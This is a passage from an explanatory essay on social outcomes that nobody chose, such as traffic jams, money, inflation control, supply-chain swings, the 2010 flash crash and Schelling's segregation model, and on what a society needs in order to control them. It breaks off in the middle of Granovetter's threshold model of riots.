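# Outcomes no one chose: emergent social systems and the limits of collective human control

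## Outcomes that people cause but nobody chooses

An unchosen outcome is a result of many people's actions that no person or group selected as a goal. Examples include traffic jams, most market prices, the grammar of English and many arms races. Social theorists have studied such outcomes since the eighteenth century to learn how a society can hold together without a master plan. They also found that people often cannot direct these outcomes, even though their own deliberate actions produce them.

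A traffic jam shows the problem on a small scale. In 2008 researchers from several Japanese universities reported putting 22 vehicles on a single-lane circuit 230 metres round, with about ten metres of road per vehicle, including its own length. *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, in the mathematics magazine Plus, reports that the drivers held a steady 30 kilometres per hour and traffic flowed smoothly at first. Then a wave of braking ran backwards round the circuit. Some cars almost stopped, and others sped up to 40 kilometres per hour to catch the car in front. The jam formed even though the track had no junction or narrowing and no driver wanted to stop. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that on a circuit of this kind the even flow lasted roughly ten minutes before the jam appeared.

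The blog post *Shockwave traffic jam recreated for first time* (2008) describes a computer model of such a jam with only two rules, in which drivers slow down when they see a car close ahead and speed up otherwise. On an empty road, a driver who brakes slightly leaves the next one enough room to ignore it. On a crowded road, the next driver has to brake too, a moment late and therefore a little harder, and the one behind brakes harder still. The circuit had no bottleneck, so jams can form without one. Some traffic engineers doubt that real jams do, and hold that a "phantom" jam is one whose bottleneck nobody has looked far enough to find. The researchers had packed the cars closely enough to make steady flow unstable, and the experiment does not show how many motorway jams begin this way.

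The jam is emergent, meaning that the interaction of the parts produces it and no part contains it alone. The wave moved backwards even though every car moved forwards. Anyone who knows the two rules and the spacing of the cars can work out where the wave comes from, so no mysterious force is needed to explain it.

Every driver on the circuit had agency, the capacity to form aims and act on them. Control is the ability to set an attainable goal, achieve it reliably, and change it later. Each driver had control over the speed of one car, within the limits set by the car ahead. All 22 drivers affected the flow of traffic, but none controlled it. Collective control is control that a group exercises through a procedure for deciding and acting together. The drivers might have had it with radios and an agreed rule about gaps, but they had neither.

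### Four questions about an outcome

Four questions help to sort cases like this. Did anyone intend the outcome? Did anyone foresee it? Could anyone have avoided it? Can anyone still correct it? The answers are largely independent, but in ordinary argument people tend to confuse the questions and gradually move from "nobody meant this to happen" to "nobody can do anything about it".

An outcome can be foreseen without being intended. In 1692 the English Parliament considered a bill to help borrowers by cutting the maximum legal interest rate from 6 percent to 4 percent. The philosopher John Locke argued that it would hurt them. According to Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, he expected people to find ways around the law at borrowers' expense. To the extent that people obeyed it, he expected less credit to be available and money to shift away from widows, orphans and others who lived on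 their savings. If the bill had passed and Locke had been right, he would have foreseen harm that its supporters did not intend.

The same law shows how an unchosen outcome can remain under control. Below the legal ceiling, the going rate of interest resulted from many separate bargains between lenders and borrowers, and nobody chose it. Suppose the rate was 5 percent and Parliament knowingly left it alone, though it could have capped it lower and could still do so the following year. Parliament chose the policy of leaving the rate alone and is answerable for that, but it did not select 5 percent as a goal, since it would have done the same at 4.5 percent. Its control was also limited, as Locke's warning suggests, because it could set the legal maximum far more surely than the amount that lenders were willing to lend.

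Whether an outcome is avoidable depends on who is trying to avoid it. No single driver on a crowded road can prevent a jam by driving well, but the operator of a toll road perhaps can. *An accident?* (2008), an Institute of Physics press release about the Japanese experiment, raises the possibility of estimating the density at which a road becomes unstable and letting on only as many cars as it can carry. A jam of that sort would be unintended but foreseeable, and the operator could both avoid and correct it.

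People can also choose an outcome that they cannot later correct. A landowner who cuts down an ancient forest for timber intends the result, foresees it and could have avoided it, but cannot put the forest back.

Money is the standard example of an outcome that people cause but nobody chooses. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (Barry, 1982) reconstructs the standard account of its origin, which the Austrian economist Carl Menger gave in 1883. Under barter, some goods can be exchanged for a wider range of things than others. A few sharp traders notice this and begin to accept those goods even when they have no use for them, because they can trade them later for what they want. The practice spreads until one good serves as money. Each trader wanted a more convenient exchange, and together they created a public institution. Menger accepted that states had sometimes created money by law, but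 argued that they did not have to. He also did not think an institution was good just because nobody had designed it. The common law, he wrote, "has proved harmful to the common good often enough", and legislation had often improved it.

### The idea from Ferguson to Hayek

The classic statement comes from the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his examples, the first person to claim a field and promise it to his children had no idea that this laid a foundation for civil law, and the first person to line up behind a leader unknowingly set a precedent for permanent subordination. Ferguson was arguing against old histories in which a Romulus or a Lycurgus invents a state. He thought people credit founders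 with practices that were already in use because they link a work to an author as they link an effect to a cause. He also argued that if people in his own age of reflection could not give up customs they knew to be inconvenient, there was little reason to think the early Romans were readier to adopt someone's plan.

Ferguson overstated this. He claimed that "no constitution is formed by concert", but twenty years later delegates in Philadelphia met and wrote one. He could have answered that they were reworking colonial charters and English law. His famous sentence is more modest and, read strictly, does not rule out that great men can influence the course of history. *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order* (2014) points out that, oddly, Ferguson attached to it a reference to the memoirs of Cardinal de Retz, who believed that they could.

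Adam Smith's version, in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), is part of an argument against restrictions on imports. Other things being equal, a merchant prefers to trade at home, where he can keep his capital in sight, judge the people he trusts with it, and rely on laws he knows if there is a dispute. He also puts his capital where its product will fetch the most. He is thinking of his own security and gain, but these two habits support domestic industry and raise the nation's income. Smith writes that "an invisible hand" leads the merchant to bring about a result he never intended. Smith claims only that this happens "frequently", and the phrase was not a doctrine for him. The economist Jonathan Wight counts three invisible hands in Smith's writings, which on the surface have little to do with one another: one concerns superstition in early religion, another the way the spending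 of the rich reaches the poor, and the third the merchant.

Where Smith saw interests that happened to agree, Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, saw wills that collide. Engels, in *Engels to J. Bloch*, a letter of September 1890, compares history to a parallelogram of forces, the diagram that physicists use to add two pushes. If one person pushes a cart east and another pushes it north with equal strength, the cart goes north-east, where neither was pushing. With *n* people the same rule gives a resultant

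R = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

where each *w* stands for the direction and strength of one person's will. R may point where no single *w* points. Everyone obstructs everyone else, in Engels's words, "and what emerges is something that no one willed". He then blocks a tempting conclusion. That people do not get what they want does not show that their wills count for nothing, because each one is a term in the sum and R would differ without it. This is the distinction between agency and control in the language of mechanics.

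Engels's parallelogram treats each push as fixed in advance, whereas a driver's braking depends on what the driver ahead has just done, and jams result mostly from such reactions. Engels also held that economic development "finally asserts itself as necessary" through all the accidents. This claim goes much further than saying that results differ from intentions, and the parallelogram does not support it, because a sum of many wills need not have any long-run direction. Engels himself conceded that nobody could explain every small German state by economics without looking ridiculous.

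In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), which Econlib rates as the first complete analysis of the subject, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why people fail to foresee the results of their deliberate actions. One reason is ignorance, since nobody can find out everything before acting. Another is error, as when people assume that what worked last time will work again. Sometimes people want the immediate result so badly that they do not look past it, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Sometimes their basic values require an act whatever the consequences. Finally, a public forecast can change the behaviour it describes and so make itself false. These reasons explain a good deal about failed policies but less about traffic jams, because drivers on a crowded motorway may all know that a jam is coming and still have no way to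 act on that knowledge together.

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, turned Ferguson's phrase into the name of a category. In *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967; republished by a Spanish journal as *Los resultados de la acción del hombre*, 2016), he blamed the Greeks for a misleading division of all phenomena into the natural and the artificial. He showed that this division confuses two distinctions, whether human action produced something and whether anybody planned it. A mountain is natural in both senses, and a watch is artificial in both. Language and money are artificial in the first sense, because people produced them, but natural in the second, because nobody planned them, so people who recognise only two categories misclassify them. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* calls the missing category the "third realm".

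Many outcomes that people cause but nobody chooses are what Hayek called spontaneous orders, which are stable social patterns, such as a language or a price system, that arise without a designer. He contrasted them with organisation, in which somebody arranges the parts according to a plan. His 1964 essay *Kinds of Order in Society* compares spontaneous orders to iron filings on a sheet of paper above a magnet. Anyone can predict the general figure that the filings will form, but not where each one will lie. Similarly, he thought societies could change the general character of an economic order by changing the law, but could not control its details, for reasons related to how knowledge is spread among people. He also thought that pursuing an income was not enough to produce a good order, and that people needed rules of morals and law as well. He held, less cautiously, that existing institutions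 had displaced their rivals because they coordinated people's actions more effectively. This leaves open who benefits from the institutions that prevail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* gives a more cautious account of language, in which languages are refined adaptations to what their speakers need, but it makes no sense to call any of them optimally efficient.

By these definitions a traffic jam is emergent and unchosen, but hardly anyone would call it a spontaneous order. Writers in Ferguson's tradition took most of their examples from institutions that people are glad to have. These examples do not support a general case for leaving things alone, though they make it easy to read the work that way. Money and traffic jams both arose as people adjusted to their circumstances out of self-interest, without considering the overall result.

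### Who "we" are

Whether we control a technology, a market or a state depends on who "we" are. In *Are We Losing Control?*, an essay on digital technology, the engineer Edward Lee asks whether "we" means the engineers of Silicon Valley, the investors of Wall Street, the politicians or all of humanity. He dismisses the last possibility, calling the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd".

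He dismisses it too quickly. A group can control something without every member taking part. England could cap interest rates in Locke's day without everyone agreeing about interest, because it had a procedure for turning some people's votes into law and courts to apply that law. So when "we" means humanity, the main question is whether there are institutions through which humanity can decide and act, and the number of people is a secondary difficulty.

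"We" can also mean each person separately. The drivers on the circuit were in control in that sense, since each controlled one car, but this did not help them. Or "we" can mean a powerful group, such as the merchants and manufacturers in Smith's chapter on the invisible hand. They lived close together in towns and could combine, and Smith thought they had invented the import restrictions he was attacking. Farmers were scattered across the country and could not combine so easily. An English merchant who said "we control the trade in woollens" might have been telling the truth about his friends, but the claim would have been false of the people who bought the cloth.

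Much confident talk about control depends on a word changing meaning mid-sentence. In "We made this, so we can change it", the first "we" refers to a great many individuals who acted separately, often over centuries. The second "we" would have to be a body capable of settling on a goal and carrying it out, and the first half of the sentence does not show that such a body exists. Hayek complained of a similar shift in the word "social", which people had come to use for aims pursued in concert, as though society were a person with purposes. It is also wrong to infer that nobody can change an outcome because nobody chose it, as the toll road and the interest rate show.

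Something often breaks the connection between the many people who act and a body that could decide the outcome. On the circuit, the crowding of the cars and each driver's delayed reaction broke it. Markets, arms races and customs must have their own mechanisms, and nobody can tell whether such a system can be corrected without knowing which ones are at work. Which mechanisms let everyone have agency without anyone controlling the outcome?

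## What a society needs in order to control something

Control can fail in several places, and listing its parts makes the failure easier to find. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) provides such a list. It also defines control as reliably achieving attainable goals, and adds that the goals must not be "a foregone conclusion". A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states any of which will do. Nobody controls the sunrise under this definition, because the sun comes up whatever people do. An honest lottery winner doesn't control the draw either, because the same method would almost always fail.

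On this account, a person, firm or state is in control when it meets four conditions. It can set goals, and replace them when they stop making sense. It has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It has requisite variety, meaning enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it faces. And its parts have goals that agree well enough with its own. The loop and the variety come from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations, which took shape in the 1940s. Goal-setting is also necessary, because a parliament that could enforce any law but could not agree on one would not be in control.

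### The four conditions at a central bank

The Bank of England tries to hold inflation to a target, and all four conditions affect whether it can. The government sets the target and has kept it at 2 percent a year for more than two decades. The Bank then sets lesser goals of its own, such as how soon inflation should return to 2 percent after a shock. If gas prices double, the Bank can allow an extra year for that return without changing the target.

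Each step in the loop takes time. Statisticians collect prices every month and publish the result the month after. A committee of nine votes on the Bank's interest rate eight times a year. The new rate then affects mortgages, business loans and spending, but most of its effect on inflation takes a year or two to arrive. The figures may be late or unrepresentative, the committee may stick to an old decision for too long, and a correct decision may take effect at the wrong time. Chin and colleagues compare this last failure to a doctor who rightly prescribes antibiotics that reach the patient too late. The committee also needs a decent model of the economy to judge what its vote will do in two years' time. Timing is even harder with new technologies, because their harms tend to show only once the technology has become hard to change. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

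The Bank's weak point when a shock comes from abroad is its limited variety of responses. A higher interest rate makes borrowing more expensive but does not increase the supply of gas. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a controller can do from what it will do, and only what it will do helps when a disturbance arrives. In 2014 the Swiss air force had jets but operated only in business hours, so the country had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours. A committee that had the power to raise rates sharply but would never use it would be in the same position.

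In September 2022, parts of the British state worked against each other. The Bank of England raised its interest rate one Thursday to slow spending, and the next day the finance minister announced about £45 billion of tax cuts to boost it. A government can get more alignment by restricting what each part can do, but this also makes the parts less able to respond to events. A law against all public borrowing would stop the finance ministry from working against the Bank through borrowing, but would also leave the ministry unable to pay for a pandemic.

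British inflation passed 11 percent that October and did not return to 2 percent until May 2024. On this account, control comes in degrees, so the Bank lost some of it and then regained it. It is harder to say how much of the recovery the Bank caused. Gas prices fell over the same period, so part of the return may have happened whatever the Bank did. The Bank never controlled the price of eggs or of any other item in the shops. Chin and colleagues compare this kind of control to that of a shepherd, who can use a dog to move the flock without directing each sheep. They ask of every case who is in control and at what level.

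Some social theorists doubt that anyone controls a society at any level. Chin and colleagues discuss 2025 work by Watson and Brezovec, who hold that political systems run on their own logic, so outsiders can disturb them but never command them. Chin and colleagues reply that the methods these critics prefer, such as watching how a system operates and shaping its conditions, come close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control. That seems right for the Bank, which works mainly by changing the cost of borrowing and gives no orders to shops and households.

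The definition is also too loose in letting an observer infer a group's goal from its behaviour. Chin and colleagues credit the field of mathematics with the goal of discovering mathematical truths, though nobody ever set it. By that test, Menger's traders, who gave rise to money by each looking for a more convenient exchange, would have been in control of money, even though they had no way of deciding together to stop. The ability to change the goal, which is part of the first condition, is a better test than the appearance of having one, and it matters most for humanity as a whole, which Chin and colleagues also treat as able to set goals.

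### How many responses are enough

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, stated the third condition mathematically in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His most quoted wording, which the Cybernetics Society reproduces, is that "only variety can destroy variety", where variety is the number of distinct possibilities.

If a controller has 3 possible responses to 12 kinds of disturbance, the outcomes can be set out in a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. The controller sees which disturbance has occurred and then picks a response. Suppose that different disturbances met by the same response always lead to different outcomes, so no outcome appears twice in a column. Each outcome then appears at most 3 times in the table and can cover at most 3 rows, so covering all 12 rows takes at least 4 different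 outcomes. The controller would need at least 12 responses to bring every disturbance to the same outcome.

Suppose a shock can raise inflation by anything from 0 to 11 steps, and a bank can lower it by 0, 1 or 2. At best, the bank can turn shocks of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, shocks of 3, 4 and 5 into 3, and so on, which leaves the four outcomes 0, 3, 6 and 9. If the bank can instead lower inflation by 0, 4 or 8, it can bring every shock down to 0, 1, 2 or 3. There are still four outcomes, as the law requires, but they are closer together. If the goal is "no more than 3", only the second set of responses gives the bank full control. The law sets a minimum number of outcomes but doesn't measure how bad they are, so a controller with few responses may do well if its goal is coarse.

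Real disturbances are not equally common, and the general form of the law allows for this by using entropy, written H. Entropy measures in bits how uncertain something is, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin. For disturbances D, responses R and outcomes E, the law is

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

It follows in three steps from the same assumption as before, that once the response is known, each disturbance gives its own outcome:

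H(E) ≥ H(E|R) = H(D|R) = H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

Learning the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain, which gives the first inequality. Once the response is known, the outcome determines the disturbance and vice versa, which gives the first equality. The second equality is a standard identity. H(R|D) cannot be negative, so dropping it gives the law. With 12 equally likely disturbances and 3 responses, at least log₂12 − log₂3 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain, as much as with four equally likely outcomes.

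The dropped term measures how far the responses vary for reasons unrelated to the disturbance. A committee that chose interest rates by rolling dice would have plenty of variety, but none of it would help control the economy. Responses have to follow the disturbance, so the controller needs information about it. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) tied his law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

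The assumption that different disturbances produce different outcomes under the same response often fails. Thick walls keep a room warm through a cold night without anyone touching the thermostat, so several kinds of weather lead to the same room temperature. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes this objection and gives the example of a bacterium, which copes with a complicated environment with only two actions, moving at random faster or slower. Household savings and long-term contracts similarly absorb some of the shocks to an economy. There is also no list of everything that can go wrong in a country, so nobody can put a figure on H(D), the variety of disturbances. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) calls applications of the law to institutions and nations "more art than science".

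The law still explains a common mistake. According to Chin and colleagues, the payments company Klarna reported that an AI system was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and resolving routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for people. Service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the firm committed to hiring staff again. The system was fast enough, but it had too few good responses to unusual cases.

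### How delay defeats correction

A controller with the right information and plenty of responses can still make things worse if its corrections come late. Let x(t) be the error at time t, such as the gap between inflation and its target, and suppose that the controller removes a multiple k of the error it saw d periods ago:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d).

Take k = 1.2, a slightly heavy hand, and an error of 10 that appears out of nowhere at time 0.

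| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d = 1 | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

Without delay, each error is a fifth the size of the last, with the opposite sign, and the error soon vanishes. With a delay of one period, the same rule makes the swings grow without limit. At time 2 the error has already passed through zero, but the next correction is based on the error of 10 from the period before, so it pushes the error down to −14.

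The longer the delay, the smaller the share of the error a controller can correct each period without making the system unstable. Errors die out only if k is below 2 when d = 0, below 1 when d = 1 and below about 0.62 when d = 2. A controller with a long delay therefore has to make small corrections, which remove the error slowly. If the delay falls between deciding and acting, the controller can avoid this limit by subtracting the correction it has sent but that has not yet taken effect from the error it sees, and applying k to what is left. With d = 1 and k = 1.2, the error then runs 10, 10, −2, 0.4 and dies away as it would without a delay, but one period later.

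People are bad at this kind of remembering. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; published in *Management Science* in 1989) gives evidence from an experiment using the Beer Distribution Game, a teaching exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next one up the chain, and the beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Each player puts a dollar into a pot, which goes to the team with the lowest total cost. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy 4 cases a week until week 5, then 8 a week for the rest of the game.

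That single increase in demand set off large swings in every team. Stocks ran out, everyone ordered more, the beer arrived all at once, and orders collapsed. The swings grew on the way up the chain. On average, orders peaked at 15 cases a week at the retailer, 19 at the wholesaler, 27 at the distributor and 32 at the factory, though customers never bought more than 8. The average team had costs of $2,028. In a computer simulation where all four positions followed a simple rule, with no more information than the players had, the team's costs were $204.

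The rule was to order

expected demand + α·(S′ − S − β·SL),

where S′ is a target, S is the beer in stock and SL is the beer already on order. The number α says how fast to close the gap, and β says how much of the beer on order to count. Sterman found that the same formula described the players' own orders well, explaining 71 percent of their variation on average. The cheapest setting of β was 1, and the players' average was 0.34. They were behaving like a diner who is still hungry and orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. One factory manager, with a β of 0, was ordering 50 cases a week at the peak and ended up with 69 in stock.

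Afterwards most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought, most drew demand that rose steeply and then fell. Some refused to believe the real figures. Because the players thought the problem came from outside, they concluded that they needed better forecasts, which would not have stopped them from forgetting what they had ordered.

Sterman kept only the 11 of 48 games that had clean records. The discarded games tended to be more extreme, so the selection probably makes the players look better than they were. The swings persisted in Croson and Donohue's (2006) *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, where every player was told how demand was distributed. This addresses a more serious doubt, that surprise caused the swings in Sterman's games, since nobody had told his players what demand would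 look like. The ban on talking cannot be the whole explanation either, because the simulated players did not talk and their costs were a tenth as high. However, the simulated players all followed the same good rule, while a sensible player in a real team still has to deal with the others' orders.

American industry shows a similar but weaker pattern. Between 1947 and 1987, output varied around its trend by 6.2 percent for consumer goods, 6.3 percent for intermediate goods and 10 percent for materials, so almost all the increase in variation came between intermediate goods and materials. Sterman admits that real managers do not forget what they have on order, but he suggests that supply on order is overlooked across a market as a whole. In commercial construction, for example, each developer knows its own plans but little about anyone else's. *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*,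 a survey of experiments with the game, therefore suggests sharing data on stocks and sales as well as shortening the delays.

### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

Each firm sees only its own part of the economy, and Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central authority can see all of it. He granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent from knowing of opportunities that may be gone next week. Such knowledge is useful only while it is fresh, and usually only to the person who has it.

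Hayek argues that statistics cannot convey local knowledge to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Decisions therefore have to rest with the "man on the spot", who also needs to know something of the wider world. Prices help provide that knowledge. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, tin becomes more expensive and its users begin to economise, without needing to know which of the two happened. The users of substitutes for tin then adjust as well, and thousands of people move in the right direction though hardly any of them know the original cause.

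In terms of Ashby's law, a market lets many people respond at once, each to disturbances close at hand. This is coordination rather than collective control, because no procedure sets a goal for the whole. Prices also reflect today's scarcity more than the response already under way. A developer who sees high rents cannot tell from them how many towers her competitors have started. Futures markets and trade statistics provide some of the missing information, but the beer game suggests that people may still overreact when they fail to account for supply already on its way.

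Hayek wrote the essay partly against the Polish economist Oskar Lange. In the 1930s Lange had proposed that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. It would post a price for each good, raise it if stocks ran short and lower it if they piled up, while managers of state-owned plants took the prices as given. This is a control loop, and its d is the time the board needs to hear about stocks and change a price. In a later essay, *The Computer and the Market*, Lange argued that an electronic computer could solve the necessary equations almost at once. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell went further, arguing that computers could work out a detailed plan for a whole economy, partly because most products use only a few of the others directly.

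Showing that the calculations for a planned economy can be done in time does not answer Hayek's 1945 argument, which was about where the data would come from. He allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the market's solution. Some recent claims about data and AI do address the source of the data. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, said in 2016 that big data would give planned economies a larger role in the future. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can turn knowledge that used to be in people's heads into something that others can own and move, which makes central decision-making more attractive.

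These claims weaken part of Hayek's case. A central office that can read every invoice and machine log no longer has to lump steamers together. But it still depends on people who may have reasons to mislead it, such as a plant manager who expects a higher quota if he admits to spare capacity. Some knowledge also doesn't exist until someone has to choose. A buyer may not know what she would pay for a house until she is about to lose it. And if firms have AI too, they will act faster and in more ways, so the planner will have more disturbances to deal with as well as more ways to respond. Nobody has yet run an economy this way with current systems, and larger computers alone will not settle the argument.

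A planner who wants to choose the output of every good needs all that knowledge, but the Bank of England needs far less because it aims at one average. Hayek observed that aggregates like this are steadier than their parts, and attributed this to people's daily adjustments, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". Because millions of people make these adjustments, the Bank can manage with few responses of its own.

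### When the system is faster than its controllers

How much delay a society can tolerate depends on how fast the thing it is trying to control changes. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same book. One kept its price just below the other's, and the other kept its price about 27 percent above the first, so each round raised both prices by roughly 27 percent. A person would have seen the mistake immediately, but nobody was checking, and Chin and colleagues report that the price passed $23 million.

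The same thing happened to the American stock market in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a report published that September by the securities and futures regulators, a fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by over 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

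At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling for some minutes, and some sold for a cent, before most prices returned to normal at around three o'clock. Investigators disagreed about the cause. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders on that day and others.

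The safeguard worked the same way whatever caused the fall. It detected the fall quickly and had only one response, which was enough because the goal was only to interrupt a runaway fall. The pause lasted just five seconds, but that was a long time for the trading programs, and it let buyers return before the next round of selling. In the equation, the pause held x still while the corrections caught up.

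Regulators soon brought in five-minute halts for individual shares whose prices moved too far too fast. On 24 August 2015, a morning of heavy selling, there were nearly 1,300 such halts, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Each halt protected the price of one security, but traders work out what a fund is worth from the prices of the shares in it, so halting some of those shares made the funds harder to value.

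## How separate choices add up to a result nobody wanted

The Bank of England can manage with few responses because people's daily adjustments tend to cancel out. In other settings, each person's adjustment gives someone else a reason to adjust in the same direction. The total can then be far from what anyone wanted, even if everyone sees the situation clearly and acts promptly.

### Mild preferences and divided neighbourhoods

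The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out the best-known example by hand. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he asked how far two groups would separate if each person only wanted at least half their neighbours to be of their own kind. He gave instructions that readers could follow with pennies, nickels and squared paper.

A board of 16 squares can show how this happens. It holds six people of type X and five of type O, leaving five squares vacant. A person's neighbours are the people on the surrounding squares (at most eight). Anyone with too few neighbours of their own type is discontented and moves to the nearest vacant square where at least half their neighbours would be of that type. The nearest square is the one the fewest horizontal and vertical steps away, and if two are equally near, the person takes the upper one. People choose without anticipating later moves. The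 discontented take turns from left to right, starting with the top row, and anyone who becomes discontented along the way has a turn afterwards.

| Row | Start | After five moves | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X O – X | O O O – | O O O – |
| 2 | X O O – | X O O – | – O O – |
| 3 | – X O X | X – – X | X X – X |
| 4 | O X – – | – X X X | – X X X |

Seven of the eleven are discontented at the start. The X in the top left corner has one X and two Os for neighbours, and moves down to row 3. The X in the top right corner, whose only neighbour is an O, moves to the bottom right. The X in the second square of row 3 moves to the bottom row. This leaves the O beside it with four X neighbours and two Os, so it moves to the top row. The O in the bottom left corner, with two Xs for neighbours, moves to the top left. The other two discontented Xs stay, because other Xs have moved in beside them by the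 time their turns come.

The X in row 2 was content at the start but became discontented when an X neighbour left in the third move. After the fifth move, it has three Os and one X for neighbours. It then moves down a row, which leaves everyone content.

The eleven people each wanted half of their neighbours to be of their own type, but the share rose from 38 percent at the start to 80 percent by the end. Everyone had at least one neighbour of the other type at first, and six of the eleven finished with none.

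Schelling's board had 13 rows and 16 columns, with 138 people placed at random. At first, about half of the average person's neighbours were of the same type, and 43 people were discontented. In one run, the share of same-type neighbours rose to about four-fifths for one type and five-sixths for the other, and the number of people with no neighbours of the other type rose from 13 to 54. The order of the moves affected the details but not the general picture. Many mixed patterns, including one like a chessboard, would have satisfied everyone, but people moving one at a time had no way to arrange themselves into such a pattern.

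Each move makes the old neighbourhood less attractive to the mover's own group and the new one less attractive to the other group. If people demand more neighbours like themselves, more of them are discontented at the start, each mover settles among more of their own kind, and each move upsets more people who had been content. These effects multiply, so segregation rises steeply as the share people demand goes from about 35 to 50 percent. When people made the mild demand that half their neighbours be like them, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by four to one or more, compared with less than 1.5 to 1 when they demanded only a third.

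Neighbourhoods can become segregated even when people do not mind living near the other group. In Schelling's model, when residents wanted three of their eight neighbours to be of their own type and did not care who the others were, just over 75 percent of neighbours still ended up alike. Schelling warned against concluding from the final board that the residents disliked one another, and against supposing that an "unseen hand" had carried out a collective wish.

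Restricting people's choices can sometimes help them. In one version of his model, Schelling placed people in a line, with one group a small minority, and limited how far anyone could travel. Those who could not reach a satisfactory place settled for three like neighbours out of eight. Enough others then joined them that everyone ended up with at least half their neighbours like themselves, after shorter journeys than if they had been free to go anywhere. The limit achieved some of what an agreement to move together would have achieved.

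Later researchers looked for similar dynamics in American cities. In *Residential Preferences and Neighborhood Racial Segregation* (1991), the geographer William Clark compared survey answers with the preferences that Schelling had assumed. The surveyed preferences were distributed differently, but they still made stable mixed neighbourhoods unlikely. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), by Card, Mas and Rothstein, used census data from 1970 to 2000 and found that in most cities a neighbourhood's white population began to fall sharply once the minority share passed a threshold between 5 and 20 percent. The threshold was higher in cities where white residents had more tolerant racial attitudes.

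These results support the idea of tipping, which Schelling developed later in his paper, but they do not show that mild preferences divided American cities. White residents who leave when 10 percent of their neighbours are from minorities want much more than half of those neighbours to be white.

The model also leaves out discrimination and income, as Schelling said at the outset. He thought his own subject might rank only third, behind those two, on grounds of civil rights and social equity. For much of the twentieth century, covenants in American property deeds barred Black buyers, and federal officials steered mortgage insurance away from Black and mixed districts. The online notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of American racial segregation. That seems right about the origins, but the model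 may still help explain why segregation lasts, since Schelling suggested that people's choices might keep it in place even if economic differences disappeared.

### One rioter or a hundred

Schelling's model gave all residents in the same group the same preferences, but the sociologist Mark Granovetter was more interested in how people differ. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who have to act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 waits until 80 people have joined.

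Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with threshold 1, and the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 is replaced by somebody with threshold 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person.

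The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, and the two crowds would look the same in any survey. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing one crowd as a mob of radicals and the other as respectable citizens with a deranged troublemaker among them.

The general rule fits in one line. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at most x, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then

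r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

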